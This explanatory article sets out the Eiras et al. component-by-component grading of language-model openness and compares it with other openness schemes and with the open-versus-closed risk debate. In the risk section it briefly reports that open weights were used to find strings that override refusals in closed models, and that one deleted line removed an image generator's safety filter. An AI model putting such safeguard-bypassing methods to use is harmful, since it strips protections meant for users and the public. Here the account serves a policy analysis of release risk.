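# Grading AI openness component by component: the taxonomy of Eiras et al. and the open-versus-closed debate

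## What can be released with a language model, and what "open" has meant

A large language model is a computer system that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Building one produces datasets, several bodies of code, tests, and a very large file of numbers that holds what the model has learned. The developer can publish any of these and withhold the rest. In public debate, people mostly ignore this and treat each model as either "open" or "closed".

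In the position paper *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues divide a model's development into components that a developer can release or withhold independently, and grade the openness of each one. They grade code and data, and count the file of learned numbers as data. They do not grade documentation, such as technical papers and dataset descriptions, though some other schemes do.

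### How a developer builds a model

Development starts with pre-training. The developer gathers a very large body of text, typically from the internet and with little curation, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training code runs the text through the model, which predicts each next token, then measures the error and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The architecture, which is also code, determines how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of general knowledge. The Pile, a public pre-training dataset, combines 22 smaller collections into about 825 gigabytes of text.

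The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of high-quality examples. Quality matters more than quantity at this stage. Meta's engineers reported that Llama 2 improved when they set aside millions of examples from other people's datasets and used fewer, better ones of their own.

The last training stage, alignment, turns the model into something like a chatbot that follows instructions. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, takes less computation and uses the comparisons without a separate reward model.

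Developers then evaluate the model on public benchmarks, and some also use private test sets, occasionally made from held-back fine-tuning data. To test safety, they may write hostile prompts and record how the model responds. Deployment needs only the weights (with their architecture) and inference code, the program that loads the weights and produces text. A company can run both on its own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers, or it can let people download them.

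Eiras and colleagues count twelve components in this process. Each of the three training stages has code and data. Evaluation adds two kinds of code and two kinds of data, and deployment adds the inference code and the weights.

### What each component is good for

What an outsider gains from one component depends heavily on which others come with it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) includes a guide to what access to each component makes possible, and the table below mostly follows it.

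| Component | With it, an outsider can | Without it, an outsider cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, at very low computing cost | use the model except through the developer's service |
| Inference code | generate text at once and see how the developer runs the model efficiently | do very little less, since a programmer can write a substitute |
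| Training code | rebuild the architecture and repeat the training, given data and enough computing power | see exactly how the developer set up the training |
| Pre-training data | search it for toxic or copyrighted text, and train a new model on it | check what went into the model |
| Fine-tuning and alignment data | study which behaviour the developer encouraged, and train other models the same way | trace a trained habit back to the examples behind it |
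| Evaluation code and data | repeat the developer's tests | confirm the results that the developer reports |

Weights differ from everything else in the table because they are the product of training, the most expensive step. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million. Having the weights avoids that cost, which somebody with all the code and data but no weights would still have to pay. The cost of matching an older model falls quickly. By their figures, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. Weights are also easy to transfer, since the files are usually under 256 gigabytes. Meta at first gave the weights of its original LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked onto the public internet within about a week.

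An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. A researcher who has only the weights can test the model's behaviour, modify the model and examine its internals, but has to guess how it was trained. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which documents the developer used or how the developer filtered them.

A researcher with only API access is at a disadvantage because the provider decides which outputs to show and can change or remove the model without warning. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, point to the many research teams that built studies on OpenAI's "davinci" models, which OpenAI later retired, so nobody could repeat the work.

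Publishing a component does not by itself give people permission to use it. That permission comes from a licence, a legal text that sets out whether recipients may use the component commercially, change it or pass it on, and on what terms. The Apache 2.0 licence lets them do nearly anything with it, while the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) prohibits a list of harmful uses. How well such prohibitions work depends on who downloads the component. Seger and colleagues observe that breaches are hard to trace once a model is available for public download. A person who plans serious harm is also unlikely to worry about breaking a licence.

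### Source code, and why a model has no equivalent

For ordinary software, "open" had a settled test. Programmers write source code, a text that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the program that a computer runs. Anyone who has the source code can see how the program works, change it and build it again. Since 1998 the Open Source Definition has set ten criteria for the code's licence. Among other things, the licence must let recipients make and distribute modified versions, and it may not exclude any group of people or field of use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, approves licences against it. A program was therefore open source if its source code was available and its licence was on the approved list. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, stresses that people have always treated this as a yes-or-no question.

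The test worked because source code alone was enough for people to understand a program, change it, and reproduce it by compiling. With a language model, these tasks require different components.

Practitioners who want to change a model usually start from its weights, which nobody can read. The training code is readable but contains almost nothing of what the model learned in training. The training data shapes the model's behaviour more than anything else, yet few people change a finished model by editing its data and retraining from scratch. Even with the same data, a developer who repeated the training would struggle to get the same model. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* contrasts this with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which anyone can rebuild reliably from its source. The organisation's *A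 Journey toward defining Open Source AI* reports that when its staff began work on AI, they could not say what the "program" was.

### The label question

Two disputes have arisen over this gap, and people often confuse them. In both, people tend to treat a model as either open or closed, with nothing useful in between. One dispute is about whether a given model counts as open source.

The Open Source Initiative gave its answer in October 2024 with the Open Source AI Definition 1.0. Under its text an AI system is open source if its terms grant everyone four freedoms, which come from the free software movement:

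- to use the system for any purpose without asking permission
- to study how it works and inspect its components
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- to share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose

People can make little use of formal freedoms without the materials to exercise them, so the developer must also publish what the Open Source Initiative calls the "preferred form" for making modifications. For a machine-learning system, this form has three parts.

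**Data information** is a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must explain where all the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list the data that others can get publicly or from third parties, including for a fee. **Code** means the complete source code for training and running the system, under approved licences. **Parameters** means the weights and similar settings, under approved terms. (The drafters wrote "terms" because it is still unclear whether copyright covers weights at all.)

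The data requirement is the contentious one because a developer can meet it without releasing all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally redistribute. They must say where to find data that is public but not redistributable, and data that others can buy or otherwise obtain. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a matching dataset from its own patients. Some critics wanted access to every training document, but the organisation replied that this would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

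Developers who call only their weights "open source" must meet the same requirements, including releasing the data information and the code. In trials of the definition, volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, mostly research models. They judged that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different legal terms, and they failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. A permissive licence is enough to make software open source if the source code is available, but it was not enough for Phi-2. Microsoft released the model's weights under the very permissive MIT licence but kept back the training code and data.

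Version 1.0 of the definition was still current at the start of December 2026. All Things Open's *Session* on the definition's first twelve months, held at its 2025 conference, was due to include an update on recommendations to the Open Source Initiative's board for a revised version. In November 2026 the Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

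### The risk question

The other dispute is about whether powerful models are too risky to release. The Open Source Initiative deliberately leaves this question out of its definition and calls the responsible development and use of AI a separate conversation. Seger and colleagues, a group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, focus on risk and deliberately set aside the dispute over the label. They disregard licences and use "open source" for any model whose architecture and weights the public can download for free, because that is the release that matters for misuse.

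Their first argument for restraint is that future models might help people without expert training obtain biological weapons, or help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure. In 2023 they thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, but that the next generation might be.

Publishing software's source code has tended to favour defenders, because many people look for flaws and fixes spread quickly. With a downloadable model, they argue, the balance shifts towards attackers. A user can remove safeguards in the inference code; deleting one line was enough to remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A user can also fine-tune the model on harmful material unobserved, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the data. Published weights can also help attackers target other models. Researchers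 used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna-7B, to find strings of characters that override a model's refusals, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, which were not available to download. Repairs are slow to devise, no one can make users install them, and a release cannot be undone.

Seger and colleagues conclude from this that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to open-source, "at least initially", and that developers should look for other ways to secure the benefits of open-sourcing, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors controlled access. They call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and ask for fine-grained standards on which components developers should release and when. Eiras and colleagues, who answer them, cite their paper as an example of calls to keep generative AI closed, but its recommendation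 is narrower and concerns only some future models.

A model's open-source status and the risk of releasing it therefore depend on different components. Suppose a developer publishes only a model's weights, under a licence that forbids commercial use. The model fails the Open Source Initiative's test because of both its licence terms and its missing components, yet anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. A model released with all its code and data but no weights also fails, but only someone able to pay for the training could put it to beneficial or harmful use.

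### Llama 2

In July 2023, Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", free for research and commercial use. It said the release included weights and starting code. Meta also argued that openness was safer, because many outside developers could test the model and find its problems.

The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's licence in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. The licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from using its outputs to train other language models. The Initiative argued that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

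The release lacked components that a different licence would not have supplied. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found scripts for running the model but no source code for training it. Meta disclosed only that the pre-training data was "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", and it kept private the more than one million human comparisons it had used for alignment. Eiras and colleagues likewise list the training code and training data as unreleased, and the weights and inference code as available under restrictions.

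Llama 2's licence keeps it from being open source under both the older software standard and the 2024 definition, and it also lacks components that the 2024 definition requires. Seger and colleagues acknowledge the licence problem but still call the model open source, because people can download the weights for free and fine-tune them as they like.

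## How Eiras and colleagues grade a model, and what they found

Eiras and colleagues published their grades in two papers. The position paper covers 40 language models released between 2019 and 2023. The extended report, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, May 2024), adds five newer models, changes some grades and states a rule that the position paper left out. Neither paper includes an overall grade for a model.

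### From licence to grade

Code gets a grade from C1 to C5, and data, including weights, gets one from D1 to D5. The lowest grade means that the developer has not published the component in any form, and the highest means that anyone may use it without restriction. For published components the grade depends on the licence, which earns one point for each of five things it lets people do:

- use the component for research
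- use it for any commercial purpose
- modify it as they like, with notice
- copyright derivative works, meaning things they make by altering it, such as a fine-tuned model
- publish those derivative works under a different licence

The points then convert into grades.

| Licence points, or form of access | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | C5 | D5 |
| 4 points | C4 | D4 |
| 2 or 3 points | C3 | D3 |
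| 0 or 1 point | C2 | D3 |
| Paid API access only | no such grade | D2 |
| Not published | C1 | D1 |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences score all five points. Llama 2's licence scores three, because it allows research and commercial use and lets people copyright what they derive from the model. A footnote to the commercial point mentions the limit of 700 million monthly users. The licence loses the points for free modification and for relicensing derivative works. Llama 2's inference code therefore gets C3 and its weights D3.

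Some components have several parts released under different terms. If every part is public, the strictest licence sets the grade, so a model trained on one dataset with five points and another with four gets D4. If the developer has withheld a part that is key to reproducing the pipeline accurately, Eiras and colleagues count the whole component as fully closed, as they explain in the extended report. If the withheld part isn't key, the licence on the public part sets the grade. This rule stops developers from earning credit for a token sample of the data, but it leaves much to the grader's judgement because Eiras and colleagues do not define "key".

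### Llama 2, GPT-4 and Pythia

The table below shows the position paper's grades for Llama 2, OpenAI's GPT-4, and Pythia, a research model from the non-profit group EleutherAI.

| Component | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training code | C1 | C1 | C5 |
| Fine-tuning code | C1 | C1 | not applicable |
| Alignment code | C1 | C1 | not applicable |
| Pre-training data | D1 | D1 | D5 |
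| Fine-tuning data | D1 | D1 | not applicable |
| Alignment data | D1 | D1 | not applicable |
| General evaluation code | C1 | C5 | C5 |
| Automatic safety evaluation code | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Utility benchmark data | not applicable | D1 | not applicable |
| Safety evaluation data | D1 | D1 | not applicable |
| Inference code | C3 | C1 | C5 |
| Weights | D3 | D2 | D5 |
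| **Fully closed** | **8 of 10** | **9 of 11** | **0 of 5** |

The last row is calculated from the published grades, excluding cells marked "not applicable". By this measure, Llama 2 is 80 per cent closed and GPT-4 82 per cent. Llama 2 has no fully open component, while GPT-4 has one, the evaluation code that OpenAI published under the MIT licence.

Yet anyone can download Llama 2's weights, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-4's. A percentage doesn't reflect this difference because it counts the weights no more than a set of benchmark questions. The grades are useful when read one component at a time, but adding them up is misleading.

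Pythia is at the open end of the scale, with the top grade in all five cells that apply to it. The other cells don't apply because its developers stopped after pre-training and had no fine-tuning or alignment data to withhold. A chatbot like GPT-4 goes through more stages, which gives its developer more chances to score badly.

### Weights without data

Eiras and colleagues chose their 40 models mainly by impact, which they judged by academic citations, monthly downloads from Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), and ratings on Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare the answers of competing models). They added some models for diversity. This is a reasonable way to find the models that mattered, but it isn't a random sample, so the shares below describe this list, not language models in general.

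Their first finding is that developers often release what people need to run a model and rarely release what went into it. Counting the position paper's grades shows how steep the drop is:

- **Weights:** 23 of the 40 models have a grade of D3 or better, so outsiders could obtain the weights under some licence.
- **Pre-training data:** 14 of the 40 have public data, and for four more the grade is uncertain.
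- **Fine-tuning data:** 14 models have a grade here, and 13 of them are fully closed. The exception is BLOOM.
- **Safety evaluation:** all five models with a grade for automatic safety evaluation code are fully closed, as are nine of the 13 with a grade for safety evaluation data.

The five models that the extended report added (DBRX, Jamba, Command R, Command R+ and Llama 3) follow the same pattern. All five have downloadable weights, and none has public pre-training data.

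Eiras and colleagues last published grades in a paper in May 2024, so the grades are now old. They also put their table on a public website and asked readers to send in corrections and missing models, but the site's front page cites only the two papers from 2024.

The closest thing to an update for later models is a yearly survey of companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Some of its questions cover the same topics as the C and D grades, but its scores can't be converted into those grades because the Index gives credit for information as well as for released components.

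Little had improved on those questions. IBM was the only company to release code that lets outsiders train and run its main model. Companies averaged 15 per cent on five questions about training data, such as its size and whether any outsider has access to it, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Twelve companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. Four companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release, and only IBM made its risk evaluation repeatable.

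Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their main model. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs were among the three most transparent companies in the Index, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, gives IBM 95 out of 100, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also reported no risk evaluations at release, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their weights closed, did report them. An outsider can therefore infer very little about whether a company published its safety tests from the fact that it published its weights.

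The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stricter marking may explain some of that fall, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a complete release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code.

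### Are the most open models the weakest?

In the extended report, Eiras and colleagues also concluded that closed models outperform open ones. They plotted each model's Chatbot Arena rating against the share of its components that were fully closed, and the most open models, such as Pythia and T5, had the lowest ratings.

In May 2024, Pythia was rated 896 and Google's T5 877, while GPT-4 was rated 1,259. But T5 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2022, and both are small, with 11 billion and 12 billion parameters respectively. Comparing them with GPT-4 therefore mixes the effects of openness with those of age and probably size.

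Age alone accounts for a lot of the difference in scores. Of the eleven rated models with downloadable weights, the four from before July 2023 (T5, Pythia, the original LLaMA and Stable LM) all scored below 900, while the seven from July 2023 onwards all scored above 1,030. Meta's Llama 3, one of the seven, reached 1,210, ahead of the closed GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 2.

Scores are less closely related to model size. Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 1,074, higher than the 1,037 scored by Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters and came out only a month earlier.

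The fairest comparison in the data is between Pythia and LLaMA, which are two months apart and have 12 and 13 billion parameters. Pythia has no closed components, while LLaMA has three: its pre-training code and both kinds of evaluation code. LLaMA scored 804, lower than both Pythia and the much older T5, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the second finding. One pair can't settle the matter, especially as neither row includes a fine-tuning stage, and ratings from a chat contest probably depend heavily on how each model was later tuned for chat.

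Fine-tuning and alignment also distort the comparison. They should raise a model's rating by making it better at answering people, and they raise its share of closed components by creating code and data that developers usually withhold. The rating and the closed share would rise together even if withholding components did not improve quality.

The trend also rests on very few models. Stability AI's Stable LM was one of the four low scorers. The position paper graded four of its seven graded components as fully closed, but the extended report graded none of them that way. This change moved one of the weakest models from the middle of the openness range to the open end, which strengthened the trend. None of the models with ratings is recent, large and fully open, so the survey cannot separate the effect of openness from the effect of age.

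Later measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever else the developers released. They put the gap at a matter of months:

- **General ability:** Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete.
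- **Cybersecurity:** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag, as the title states. The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3.
- **Private tests:** *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth.

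Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the date of the latest figures, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 had been roughly two to six months behind at launch.

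The gap in scores has also narrowed. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models three to six points behind the leading closed ones in April 2026, down from about 13 points a year earlier. The difference was still large on the hardest tests. On one set of research-level physics problems, the top three open-weight models scored between 4 and 12 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 27 per cent.

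So closed models are still generally ahead, by a modest margin. There is much less evidence that models get worse the more of their components are open.

### Problems with the scale

The most awkward grade on the scale is D2, for data available only through a paid API. The other published grades describe what a licence allows people to do with a component they have obtained, but people never obtain a component graded D2. GPT-4's weights get D2 although they have never left OpenAI's control, and Llama 2's get D3, one step higher. Eiras and colleagues also group the grades into three classes (fully closed, semi-open and fully open), which puts both sets of weights in the same class, semi-open.

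Because the data scale includes a level for API access, it also has one fewer licence level than the code scale. The weights of Meta's OPT model are licensed only for research, which earns one point. Code on those terms would get C2, but OPT's weights get D3, the same grade as Llama 2's, whose licence earns three points.

Each freedom counts equally in the scoring, so a licence that forbids commercial use can score the same as one that allows it. The C4AI licence on Cohere's Command R forbids it and gets three points, the same as Llama 2's licence, which allows it. The scoring also leaves out bans on particular harmful uses. The Responsible AI Licence has such bans but still gets the points for research and commercial use. It loses only one point, because derivative works must keep its terms.

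The graders also applied their rules unevenly. The Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0 requires people to publish derivative works under the same licence, so it should earn four points. The position paper grades Stable LM's pre-training data D4 and its weights D5, although both carry this licence. The extended report makes the two consistent by raising the data to D5, but under the taxonomy's fifth question, it should have lowered the weights to D4 instead.

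The last problem is that the grades ignore documentation, so a developer who explains a component without releasing it gets no credit. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B and the Emirati model Falcon both came with papers that describe their training in detail. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left such details out. All three models get C1 for pre-training code because none of the developers released any. The grades therefore don't show that someone trying to repeat the training would get real help from the Falcon paper and almost none from OpenAI's report. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that judging the descriptions would take a full study of reproducibility.

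## Other graded schemes, compared on the same models

Eiras and colleagues grade each component separately without combining the grades, so readers comparing two whole models have to decide which grades matter most. Other researchers have combined the components into a single level, class or score. Their schemes use much the same facts, but the results can differ sharply. BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built together under the name BigScience, is fully open under one scheme but does not meet the minimum requirements of another.

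### One position for a whole release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. DeepMind's Gopher is an example.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks in between.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
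4. API: outside programs can send requests to the model, as with the original GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: people can download the model, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: anyone can download every component.

At levels three to five, the developer also chooses whether to give access to everyone or only to approved applicants. Solaiman considers this screening unreliable for downloadable models, because approved researchers can pass the files on.

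Solaiman sorts the components of a release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, the materials for analysing its risks, and the materials for replicating it. The ladder doesn't record which of these a developer has released, and Solaiman acknowledges that it "does not fully capture the nuance of the many components". A developer who publishes weights and training code is on the same rung as one who publishes only weights, whereas the taxonomy would give them different grades for pre-training code.

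The top level is also fairly easy to reach, because it requires only basic access and documentation across the components, whatever the licence terms. Solaiman therefore counts BLOOM as fully open, although its weights carry a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) that forbids certain uses.

Solaiman places each system according to how its developer first released it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. Solaiman puts it on the staged rung and notes that it might count as downloadable today. This rung fits the ladder badly because it describes a release schedule rather than an amount of access. By the last stage, people had far more access to GPT-2 than to anything on the hosted or API rungs above it. Eiras and colleagues graded GPT-2 years after the last stage and gave its weights D5, their highest grade.

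Recording how each model was first released lets us follow developers' habits over time. Solaiman found that developers limited access to language models more often after GPT-2, and that models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally towards the open end. The taxonomy's grades can't show such a trend by themselves, because they describe what was available when the graders looked.

### Who can use a released component

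Two years later, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that this way of thinking was too narrow. A release makes a component available, but people also need the means to use it. The paper divides those means into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and software tools) and utility (qualities such as the languages a component covers).

Hardware is the easiest of these to quantify. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. Those chips cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, not counting servers and electricity. Running the model at its original precision, with the longest inputs it accepts, took twelve chips, which cost about $300,000. DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, needed about $256,000 worth of chips.

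Few individuals or university groups can spend that much, so most would pay a company to run the model. They would not necessarily save money by choosing an open-weight model. In the figures Solaiman and colleagues collected, a million input tokens cost $5 with Llama 3.1 405B, $3 with Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at most 27 cents with DeepSeek v3.

The largest open-weight models have grown since then. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its comparison of open-weight models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Smaller versions can cost much less to run. DeepSeek has published small models, trained to imitate its larger ones, that run on a personal computer.

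A component's grade in the taxonomy doesn't depend on the hardware or software needed to run it. Weights can get D5 whether the model runs on a laptop or needs a room full of servers. Training code can get C5 even if outsiders mostly can't run it because it depends on software libraries that only the developer's staff can use.

Usability also affects risk. A simple chat interface helps people with little technical skill, including those who want to do harm, and developers can add one to a closed model as easily as to an open one. It would be hard to turn any of this into a lasting grade, though, because chip prices change from month to month and a cost that a university department can't afford may be trivial for a bank.

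### Completeness and licence terms

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "open" that people confuse: how much a developer has released and what the licences allow. It calls the first completeness and reserves "openness" for permissive licensing. Under these definitions, releasing every component under restrictive terms is complete but not open, while releasing only the weights under Apache 2.0 is open but very incomplete.

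The taxonomy records both properties on one scale. A reader can separate them by counting the missing components (C1 or D1) and then looking at the grades of the rest.

The Model Openness Framework has 17 components, five of which are documentation. White and colleagues arrange them in three classes, each including everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
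| III, Open Model | architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short standard descriptions of the model and its data (a model card and a data card) |
| II, Open Tooling | all of Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | all of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and copies of the weights saved during training |

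Each component's licence either passes or fails. A developer who withholds the training code, or publishes it under restrictive terms, can still reach Class III. But if the weights carry a restrictive licence, the model gets no class, whatever else the developer has released. Training datasets are an exception and count towards Class I under any licence or none.

White and colleagues' classes measure completeness, and only for models that have already passed the licence test. White and colleagues warn readers not to mistake the classes for "a gradient measure of openness". They contrast their approach with Solaiman's ladder, on which both BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-J are fully open. Under their own rules, GPT-J is open because it uses Apache 2.0, but BLOOM is only "source-available", meaning people can obtain it but not use it freely.

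White and colleagues prefer classes to a calculated index because developers can see from a class exactly what to release next. The drawback is that a model that misses the lowest class gets no credit for what its developers did release. BLOOM came with its training code and thorough documentation, but a single clause in the licence for its weights keeps it out of every class, along with models whose developers released nothing. Developers classify their own models using an online tool, and White and colleagues rely on other people to challenge false claims.

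### Adding up points

In a points-based scheme, by contrast, a small difference in openness changes the score only slightly. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse judge each model on 14 dimensions and award one point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed. Five dimensions cover the availability of the source code and of the data and weights for both the base model and its fine-tuned version. Six cover documentation, and the other three are a software package, an API and the licence.

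All 14 dimensions count equally, so documentation is worth up to six points and the licence only one. A peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the whole pre-training dataset. In principle, a model with full marks only for documentation would score six, twice as much as one with full marks only for its licence and both sets of weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse counted the dimensions equally for simplicity and say that others may prefer to count training data more heavily. They also expect companies to lobby for whichever dimensions are easiest to satisfy.

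They treat licences in nearly the opposite way to White and colleagues. Their written criteria accept either a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative or a RAIL licence, and suggest that RAIL may suit any system above the lowest risk category in European law. On that wording, the restrictions that disqualified BLOOM from its class in the Model Openness Framework would not lower its grade here.

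Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) have continued the work as the European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and now use 15 features. When a model has no separate base version, the index's editors enter the same judgement twice, once for the base model and once for the version people use. Pythia's developers would therefore get double credit for their public data under this rule, but they get a single grade for it in the taxonomy of Eiras et al.

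The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also adds up points but scores fewer items. Its Openness Index, launched on 1 December 2025, scores six items at up to three points each (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

| What the company marks | What earns all three points |
|---|---|
| Access to weights | anyone can download them |
| Licence for weights | commercial use without having to credit the developer, and no other meaningful limits |
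| Access to training data | the developer shares all of it |
| Licence for training data | the same freedoms as for weights |
| Disclosure of methods | full technical details |
| Training code | the complete pipeline, with commercial use allowed |

The two data marks are averages over pre-training and the later training stages. The company then converts the total, which is out of 18, to a score out of 100.

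Unlike Eiras and colleagues, Artificial Analysis gives credit for explaining a component without releasing it. Llama 3.3 70B gets one point out of three for access to pre-training data because Meta described its sources. Like the taxonomy, the Index awkwardly rates API access on the same scale as downloadable weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets two points out of three for access to its weights, which Anthropic has never released, and GPT-5.1 gets one because its API hides some of the model's output.

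On 5 December 2026 the top fourteen entries all scored 89. They came from three organisations: the Allen Institute for AI (which makes the OLMo models), the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models. Artificial Analysis's component marks show that all fourteen lost two points on training data, which is public and free for commercial use but under licences that require users to credit the source. So a developer can release everything and still score 89, because the last 11 points depend on a fairly minor legal condition.

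Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came next with 83. GPT-5 nano, o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast were at the bottom with 6 each, or one point out of 18.

The most capable open-weight models are not among the most open. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Inkling 2 Small highest for intelligence among open-weight models, but none of the four was in the top fifteen for openness. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 for intelligence, against 14 for the Nemotron model. The company says it doesn't presume an "optimal" score on its Openness Index, since safety, competition and the law can all be reasons to withhold something.

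### BLOOM, Llama 2 and GPT-2 side by side

The table below lists the placement of three models under each scheme. "Inferred" marks a placement that follows from a scheme's published rules but that its makers have not published.

| Scheme | BLOOM | Llama 2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gradient | fully open | downloadable, with a gate (inferred) | staged |
| The taxonomy, weights only | D4 | D3 | D5 |
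| Model Openness Framework | source-available | no class (inferred) | licence for weights passes, class depends on documentation (inferred) |
| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 14 dimensions | close to fully open, rated as BLOOMZ | open-weight at best | not rated |
| Openness Index, points for weights | 4 or 5 of 6 (inferred) | 4 of 6 (partly inferred) | 6 of 6 (inferred) |

Very little of the disagreement is about facts, and nobody disputes which files BigScience, Meta and OpenAI published or which licences they chose. GPT-2 has two different results, both correct, because Solaiman recorded how OpenAI began the release and Eiras and colleagues recorded how it ended. The BLOOM comparison is also slightly mismatched, because Liesenfeld and Dingemanse rated BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, while Solaiman left out fine-tuned versions.

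The choice of components matters more for Llama 2. It would be on the second-highest level of Solaiman's scale, because approved users can download its weights and only a release of every component ranks higher. In the European index's list of August 2026, which appears to run from most to least open, BLOOMZ is third of about 120 models and Llama 2 is in the bottom fifth. Almost every model on that list has downloadable weights, so a model's place depends mostly on its data, code and documentation, and Meta released little of these with Llama 2.

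BLOOM's grades depend almost entirely on how each scheme treats a licence that forbids harmful uses. Solaiman ignores the licence, Eiras and colleagues deduct one licence point, White and colleagues fail the model, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse regard such a licence as desirable. The graders disagree about whether a ban on harmful uses is a defect or a safeguard, and no further fact about BLOOM could settle that.

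If BigScience and Meta both moved their models to Apache 2.0, BLOOM's weights would rise from D4 to D5, and the model could then qualify for a class in the Model Openness Framework. Llama 2's weights would rise from D3 to D5, but the model would still get no class, because even Class III requires a data card. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that Meta had published no documentation of Llama 2's training datasets.

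## Whether grading by component answers the all-or-nothing view

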